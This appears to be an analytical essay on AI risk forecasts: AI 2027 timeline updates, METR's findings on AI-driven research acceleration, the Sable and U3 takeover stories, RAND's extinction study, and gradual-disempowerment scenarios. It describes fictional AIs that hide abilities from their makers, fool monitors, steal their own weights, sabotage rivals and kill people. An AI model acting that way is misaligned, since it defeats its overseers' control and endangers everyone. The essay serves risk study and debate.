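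Part of that change came from data showing that METR's time horizon was growing faster, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also revised his judgment of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

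In August the authors added a method that does not need a time horizon and instead uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's coders. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought the gain above 1 was doubling every five months. He guessed that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was earlier, November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, though Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

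Then METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

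The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

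Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to imply that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, they had judged that events were running behind the story. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns how far AI has come and the later one concerns how much it speeds up developers' work. Real companies may be getting more help from weaker systems than OpenBrain did.

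All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A SAR is an AI that a company would prefer on its own to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

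Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations put a SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027, but only after they discard every simulated future that doesn't match the measured acceleration of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. A result that unlikely is reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Lifland and colleagues focus on what the model got wrong and say they reached no strong conclusions.

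Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Training compute supplies part of the progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the required speed-up towards tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

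### Objections to the new forecast

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report covers only how far AI is automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI research will be automated. They doubt the next step, from automated AI research to superintelligence, because an AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields that can only be gathered slowly in the real world. METR's report contains no evidence on that step.

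Tadepalli also thinks the staff polls can't be right. He uses a simple model in which progress on algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where the compute is what researchers use for experiments. If AI makes each researcher seven times faster, losing the AI would do as much harm as dividing that compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or nearly 11, so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to giving up its best models. He suspects its researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the newest models. In the same model, this implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster.

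The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older but capable system, and so left out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave them. It was also a different company. But Tadepalli has good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. Newsroom America recounts an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

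His point about compute is stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) takes this into account and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could reply that AI is still the underlying cause if Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. The difference still matters for a forecast, because better AI can help produce better AI again, while a company can expand its experiments faster than before only as long as it can find the chips and the money.

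Google DeepMind's recovery also fits the forecast poorly. Its latest public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its reported results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI-driven research already determined which company was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains.

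Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares *AI 2027* with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The tasks that AI can complete with 80% success are 111 times as long in *AI 2027* as in OpenAI's data, and 114 times as long as in Google's. Naam also gives a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calls this 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which puts that figure at about 12 minutes.

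This does not show that AI 2027's forecast of METR's time horizon was wrong. The time horizon is measured on tasks that a computer can score, and on those the scenario was about on pace at the end of 2025. Naam shows that such tasks are a poor guide to messy work in a real company, and the scenario depends on AI doing that work. However, Naam's comparison uses little if any data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

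Anthropic could settle part of this by publishing more. It had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and said it aimed to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As Cotra notes, the missing material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The new forecast relies most on the figure for AI's contribution. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it is close to doubling its pace of progress through AI.

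METR has some claim to readers' trust. It took no payment from Anthropic, and it openly criticised the redactions at the risk of losing access in future. It was also not looking for a dramatic result, since its team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also suggests that Congress should ask for the full report. Anthropic has probably speeded up, but outsiders cannot tell from public information whether AI caused most of the speed-up or extra chips accounted for half of it, and the AI 2027 authors' dates depend on which it was.

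### Early milestones and the ending

Almost all the predictions graded so far come from the opening of the story, before AI does most of OpenBrain's research. The events that decide the ending, Agent-4's deception and the committee's vote, come later.

AI 2027's accurate early predictions support it only against accounts that predicted something else for the same period. They are strong evidence against the view that AI would stall in 2025, but they should hardly change the odds between advanced AI turning on its makers and developers aligning it. People who expected rapid progress would have predicted much the same revenue, test scores and time horizons for 2026 whichever of those outcomes they expected.

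Speed matters to the ending. If the takeoff does come in 2027, real companies will have as little time as OpenBrain did, and their rivals will be closer behind. However, the poor record on social predictions is a reason to trust the ending less. The plot doesn't depend on the predicted protest that never happened, but the ending depends on how officials, executives and voters behave under pressure, which is where AI 2027 has been least reliable. The real outcome could therefore be better or worse than the story's.

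The next large test is whether a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027. The authors think one probably will, while the Forecasting Research Institute puts only a 26% chance on a "fast year" of AI development driven by automated research by the end of 2027, according to Newsroom America. A SAR would show that the authors were right about speed, but not whether it had hidden goals. Outsiders might not even learn that it existed. *MIT Technology Review* warns that companies may stop releasing their best models once these are worth more as internal tools than as products. If that happens, this could be the last check of *AI 2027* that outsiders can make.

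## The Sable story: one AI escapes control and kills everyone

The story at the centre of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, follows one company's AI system as it escapes, gathers money and machines, and eventually kills everyone. The worse ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, depends on two rival governments and a committee vote.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and Soares is its president. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced MIRI's new strategy, "death with dignity", on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than better-connected groups, and it answered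 "moral clarity".

Fears like theirs have since reached a wider public. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported in September 2026 that researchers at Anthropic were openly warning that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". According to Axios, experts generally worry either that people will use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or that they will lose control of it, as they do in the Sable story.

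### From a maths test to an empty planet

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the plot in detail. In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a reasoning model with a long-term memory similar to a person's. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on at once, and it reasons in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. To see what it can do, Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and gives it hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

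Passages from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give the scale of the run. Sable thinks with 100 vectors a second on each chip, and 16 hours is 57,600 seconds, so by morning it has produced

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors.

If each vector counted as one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need more than 14,000 years to think that many words.

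Sable's training has left it with tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. Galvanic has good reason to like these tendencies, because they make Sable better at solving problems. But Sable no longer follows them only to solve the math problems, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, an answer to readers on the book's website. It uses about 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the problems and the rest of the night's capacity to learn and to improve how it thinks.

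A forum post, *Early stage goal-directedness*, explains why this leads to trouble. Sable has a jumble of half-formed goals that sometimes conflict, much as a person may want both to eat ice cream and to lose weight. It will resolve these conflicts somehow, but there is no guarantee that it will do so as its owners would. Whatever it ends up pursuing, it could get more of it with more resources and fewer restrictions.

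Overnight, Sable's thinking changes so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise its plan to escape. Sable also arranges for its next round of training to pass the plan on to later copies. It solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention.

Galvanic's engineers are pleased, and days later the company releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies on the customers' networks start working together. They steal Sable's weights, the eight-terabyte file of numbers that makes up the trained model. They also get 2,000 GPUs, either by paying with stolen money or by diverting computing capacity. That is only 1% of the chips Sable had on its first night, but nobody is monitoring them.

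Sable wants to make itself more intelligent, but, like its makers, it can't train itself further without risking a change in its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign its mind by hand. So it replaces Sable-mini, the smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public, with a version of its own design. Over the next two months, Sable earns wages as a remote freelancer, runs scams, befriends lonely people, influences lobbyists and promotes research on robots.

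Three months after that, Sable's main worry is that somebody will build a competitor. It sabotages rival companies but can't reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. It therefore wants to weaken humanity without losing the power stations and factories it still needs. Sable causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months and leaves the survivors relying on Sable-mini for treatment. With so many workers dead, resistance to automation disappears, and humanoid robots take over more jobs as people continue to die.

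Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand its own workings, rewrites itself repeatedly and becomes a superintelligence. In about a week it develops molecular factories that can copy themselves as often as once an hour. At that rate a gram of them would grow to about 17 tonnes in a day and would outweigh the Earth within four days, if nothing ran short. In the story the limit is heat, and Sable lets the oceans boil to cool its fusion reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. If it didn't, they would die anyway, from the heat or because solar collectors covered the farmland or blocked out the sun.

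### Which details the ending needs

In a coda to the story, Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction, because an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it. So by their own account most of the plot is incidental, including the theft, the freelancing and the pandemic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and understandable path. Galvanic could have just told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the maths test to the superintelligence.

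AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the book and tested some of this by changing the plot. In the video, Sable reasons in tokens, the fragments of text that today's language models produce. It runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and it adjusts its own weights directly. The story still ends in disaster, and AI in Context concludes that a risky scenario might need only more capable versions of existing technology.

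The change to tokens complicates the plot, though, because a Sable that thinks in text leaves a record. In *AI 2027*, the researchers in the better ending get their chance because they can read the AI's reasoning. A story with a text-based Sable therefore needs a reason why nobody at Galvanic reads the record, or why nobody acts on it.

The choice of the Riemann hypothesis matters as little to the plot as the number of chips. Galvanic needs a task hard enough to occupy Sable overnight, and Sable needs an achievement to hide. Any famous problem that was unsolved when the book came out would serve both purposes. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, so real systems have reached something like the mathematical ability that the story gives Sable. But the plot depends on Sable concealing that ability. A system that helps people publish a proof has evidently not hidden that skill,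 but this is little evidence of whether it would hide another when it had more to gain.

The Riemann hypothesis also appears in an older thought experiment, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. As *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes it, people ask an AI for a proof, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing machinery, which kills humanity. The task is essential to that story, because the AI takes it literally and cares about nothing else. Sable hardly cares about its task, because Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about goals that nobody assigned.

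The story depends on Sable having those goals and on the company failing to notice them in time. Sable also has to escape its owners' control permanently, and no other AI or institution can be able to stop it while it is still fairly weak. Before people are gone, it needs machines that can keep the electricity on without them. The pandemic could be replaced by another event, but something has to end Sable's dependence on human workers.

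### Clymer's two years

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote another takeover story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), which he described as neither a prediction nor pure fantasy. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with a narrated version of the story, presents it as grounded in current industry trends. The story starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. A company then trains a far more powerful successor, U3, in loops of self-improvement, and U3 quickly automates the company's research.

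People at the company worry about U3's alignment and about its thought processes, which they can't read. They mostly carry on because the company has commercial rivals and their country has foreign rivals. Meanwhile, U3 develops its own goals while appearing cooperative. It becomes superintelligent, then secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure.

Clymer gives dates and explains how existing products lead to the dangerous system and why the warnings are ignored. Yudkowsky and Soares give no dates, and Sable already has its unusual abilities when it first appears.

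The two stories also put the main events in a different order. Sable escapes first and becomes superintelligent three years later, so in the meantime it has to avoid getting caught by people who are collectively still stronger than it is. U3 is superintelligent before it makes its move. That makes the takeover easier to believe, but the story requires an intelligence explosion inside one company within two years, which critics of *AI 2027*'s timelines doubted. Readers may prefer Clymer's version if they find Sable's luck implausible, or Sable's if they expect AI research to hit bottlenecks. Clymer's two years end in early 2027. If nothing like this has happened by then, that will count against the story's speed more than its sequence of events.

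### Warning signs, rivals and defenders

Galvanic runs a new kind of system overnight without knowing what it can do, and puts it on the market within days. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they expect real companies to blunder sooner and more stupidly. They say people once assured them that nobody would be dumb enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. They also admit that a careful company would have been harder to write about, because the AI that eventually got past it would have to be more intelligent. In *Part II*, the website's list of short answers, they respond to the opposite complaint by explaining that Galvanic is fairly careful in order "to provide a challenge to Sable".

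Their last reply is that a slip would happen eventually anyway, as long as companies keep building more intelligent systems that they can't align. This may be true, but it defends the book's general argument rather than the story. It also assumes that the extra time a careful company gains would not be enough to solve alignment. *AI 2027* has a branch in which a company heeds the warnings it gets and a few months are enough, though it calls that outcome optimistic.

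Yudkowsky and Soares call the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity at large, "one of the weakest points in the story". They seem to mean that this is where people could most easily have stopped the disaster. A company paranoid enough to shut Sable down at the first warnings, and to back off completely when its next few ideas also produced warnings, would not have killed anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to conclude that the world should intervene at that point.

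Sable's lack of rivals is harder to defend. The reader of 80,000 Hours' article on AI takeover who doubted that any plan could go so perfectly also argued that a slow takeover leaves time for several AI systems with different goals to appear. Each would see the others as its greatest threat. They might fight one another, or attack humanity prematurely to stop people from building more AI systems, and either would expose them.

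In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human at Go, and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class on release. Similar systems can also have very different effects. In a nuclear chain reaction, what matters is how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Take a reaction that starts with one neutron and runs for 500 generations. The expected number at the end is

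0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 or 1.02⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 20,000,

so a difference of 4% in the ratio separates a reaction that dies out from one that explodes. They suspect that a similar threshold separated humans from chimpanzees, and that at least one more lies between current AI and AI that can develop its own technologies.

The arithmetic shows that such thresholds exist in physics, but they call the idea that AI has one their best guess. Without a threshold, the plot's timing is a problem. Sable starts sabotaging its competitors about five months after it takes over Sable-mini. The AI Futures Project put the real gap between the leading American companies at no more than two months, so on ordinary trends, competitors would have AIs as capable as Sable well before the sabotage began.

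Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it hardly matters whether one AI or a group takes power at humanity's expense. That's right if the rivals are all misaligned and can strike a deal, since people would get nothing from it. But the reader's objection was that the AIs might fail to reach a deal, or might expose each other while trying. A story with factions would have had to show how they succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares left factions out partly because the factions' politics would have distracted readers.

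The world's defenders do little to hinder Sable either. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments could screen the work of laboratories that make DNA and greatly improve internet security, but they doubt this would help much. American regulators struggle even to close known holes in the telephone network that let foreign spies listen to officials' calls. And if people did block the obvious routes, a superintelligence would find another, perhaps by starting a religion or buying robots for its own laboratory.

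RAND's *Infinite Potential* gives some support to the view that defenders would struggle. In its exercise, participants played the senior American officials who advise the president on national security, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack, since the international response depended on it. Sable spends months stealing, freelancing and befriending people on social media, so officials might not even know there was an attack to trace.

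Still, the reply about other routes concerns a superintelligence, and Sable doesn't become one for three years. Until then it can't redesign itself, and a network with no outside connection is enough to keep it out of a military laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares kept it at that level for as long as they could to make the story easier to follow. As a result, the story has a long middle section in which good security, a suspicious bank or an alert engineer could make a difference. If they rely instead on the faster version, where Sable becomes superintelligent almost at once, the defenders no longer matter, but the story also loses most of the steps that a reader can check.

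### Getting from intelligence to physical power

The same reader of 80,000 Hours' article pointed out that an AI needs electricity and people don't. The reader expected the AI to lose a conventional war against people today, because nearly all military equipment has some manual parts.

Sable avoids such a war. It works through people who don't know what they are helping, and it keeps most of humanity alive until robots can run the power stations. The early steps have precedents. 80,000 Hours mentions the Stuxnet virus, which in 2010 destroyed Iranian centrifuges that had no connection to the internet, and a theft of $624 million in cryptocurrency that went unnoticed for six days. People carried out both without superhuman help. For the later steps, RAND has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

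The molecular factories are much more speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ending as their best guess about what is physically possible. But physics might allow a machine that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how to build in a week. In the story, the experiments are quick because molecules have only tiny distances to move, and Sable can run huge numbers of them at once. That makes the experiments faster, but it doesn't help Sable build the first instruments or find out why something failed. Tadepalli raised the same doubt about the 2027 forecasts.

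The story's ending doesn't require nanotechnology. By the time Sable becomes superintelligent, the human population is dwindling and robots do a growing share of the work, so Sable could reach the same ending more slowly with ordinary factories.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND examined whether an AI could physically kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the design in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. The collapse of civilisation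 didn't count as extinction, since some people would survive it.

They examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

The researchers found pandemics harder to dismiss. Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000. It would have to kill 99.99995% to leave only 4,000, so an AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers couldn't say this was likely, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying they "cannot rule out the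 possibility".

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that mass-producing them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

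In all three cases the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four capabilities would fail, and that extinction was not plausible unless someone or something was trying to cause it. Even then, it would be immensely difficult. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits, but he supports safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance.

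This result is less reassuring than it first appears, because three sceptics who set out to show that no such scenario existed found one that might refute them and another they couldn't exclude. They also looked at each method mainly separately. The report notes that a capable adversary might combine several, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

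The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected to the question itself in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It sees no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods that humans have already thought of. Its main point is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then kill people by any means and at any pace.

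One commenter complained that the reply never gives a concrete example of how an AI would do it, and the Dutch case doesn't quite supply one. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already on its soil, and an AI would first need an equivalent of that army. But the Observatory is right that the order of events matters, as the Sable story shows. RAND's team thought extinction required intent and concealment because they pictured an AI opposed by people who still ran the world. By the time Sable boils the oceans, nobody can stop it, so it has nothing to hide and need not even be aiming at extinction. It has also acquired the other three capabilities on RAND's list, which took three years.

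RAND's findings are therefore evidence against a sudden massacre by an AI that has only just escaped. They are much weaker evidence against a massacre by an AI that has already taken control from humans, because the hard part of that scenario is taking control, which RAND didn't study.

### Starting a disaster, spreading it and preventing recovery

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is a failure-mode analysis that offers a way to break such stories into parts. It treats the start of a disaster, its spread and the failure of recovery as separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence. It does not estimate probabilities. It describes a catastrophe as a chain of seven links, and the Sable story has something that fits each one.

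| Link | In the Sable story |
|---|---|
| AI creates a hazard | Sable acquires goals of its own and a plan to get free |
| The hazard has real effects | Copies steal the model's weights and obtain chips |
| The effects spread widely | The altered Sable-mini goes out to the public |
| Intervention fails | Sable covers its tracks and sabotages competitors |
| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | A tenth of humanity dies |
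| Preservation or recovery fails | Robots replace the dead, and the survivors depend on Sable |
| The outcome is permanent | A superintelligence uses up the planet |

The evidence is weaker for the lower rows of the table. Researchers have studied how trained systems come to pursue goals their designers didn't intend. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this work can establish particular failures, but deny that it establishes a probability of extinction. A financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would still leave people alive in many different places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them could hold out or rebuild. In the Sable story, the survivors can't because they rely for medical care on the AI that is killing them. That explanation covers only this story, and evidence that an AI can deceive its makers does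 not support it.

Defenders could stop this particular chain of events by breaking any essential link, so laboratory screening or better security at Galvanic would have been worth having. Sienicki and Sienicki add that other routes to the same outcome might remain open, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about a superintelligence. How much a barrier reduces the total risk depends on how many routes remain and whether several of them share a weakness, such as every hospital relying on the same model.

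They express the general worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor, restrain and interrupt them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The formula is shorthand, since nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity. A growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have started with a wide margin. A gap can also be too large already without growing, as Galvanic's was on the night of the test, when the company relied on precautions it had checked only against earlier models.

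Extinction is one of three permanent outcomes in the analysis, along with a collapse from which civilisation can't recover and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment could happen without an escape or a pandemic, if people handed AI one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

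## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), humanity dies out although no AI escapes and nobody sets out to seize power. His story, which he calls the production web, begins when several technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and it soon replaces some chief executives. Firms that leave decisions to people are slower and start losing business.

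The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another. Together they cover raw materials, land, construction, power and robotic manufacturing, so they can keep running without anything from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawyers can't build a case because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people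 need and machines don't.

Critch tells the story four times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries must relax theirs or fall behind. The fastest version goes from a new digital currency to factories spreading across the Earth's surface in little more than a year.

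Every version of the story ends the same way, whatever order the jobs disappear in, because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If Critch is right, aligning or shutting down a single company would achieve little, since others would carry on without it.

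### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a quieter failure in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). A political campaign, for example, can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can quickly measure that. In this scenario, AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions get much better at hitting targets they can measure but fall further behind on the purposes those targets were meant to serve.

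Christiano's investors, for example, own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Eventually their advisers learn to convince them that they have had an effect when they haven't. Legislators pass laws that only seem to solve problems. For a while people notice such failures and choose better measures. But the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they hand that job to AI, which also pursues something measurable.

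Nobody has to die in this half of the essay. People really do get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers disagree about whether things are going well. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone recognises the failure. Critch's firms eventually have no reason to keep people happy, whereas Christiano's institutions go on looking successful, which makes their failure harder to notice. (The second half of his essay adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which brings it closer to the takeover stories.)

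### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation for stories like these. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice are the visible forms of control, but this dependence on people's work and cooperation is easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

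For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work more cheaply, that income will go elsewhere, and firms will produce for whoever receives it. Employers have good reason to switch because they can copy an AI worker, run it day and night, and avoid most of the taxes and rules that apply to human staff. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which speeds up the change.

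Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, a harmful idea no longer needs human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona named Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even a model from another company would adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

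States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could put many more governments in that position by producing most of the taxable wealth. It could also replace the police and soldiers who might disobey an order.

When people lose influence in one of these systems, their influence in the others weakens. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which changes the law and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they rely on a state that has little need of them.

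None of this requires an AI to disobey its owner. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than today but have little say in anything, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

A simple example shows how the economic and political parts fit together. The figures are illustrative except for the 60% labour share, which comes from real data.

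| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits, at 20% | 8 | 54 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 63 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

Output triples while wages halve, so the government has far more money but depends far less on wage earners for it. If everyone went on strike today, the government would lose at least 69% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasted, and probably more, because most businesses can't make a profit without staff. In the later economy, it would lose only 14%, because the machines would keep working.

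Workers needn't be poor in this future. Their after-tax income falls from 42 today to 21, but if the government gave them all 37 of its extra revenue, they would have 58, more than they started with. Almost two-thirds of that income would then depend on the government's goodwill. In this example, workers own no shares. The more of the 270 in profits they owned, the less they would depend on the government.

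### Slow damage followed by a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example of accumulative risk is the "perfect storm MISTER" scenario, whose name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs, and forged material is so common that rational public debate has become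 nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

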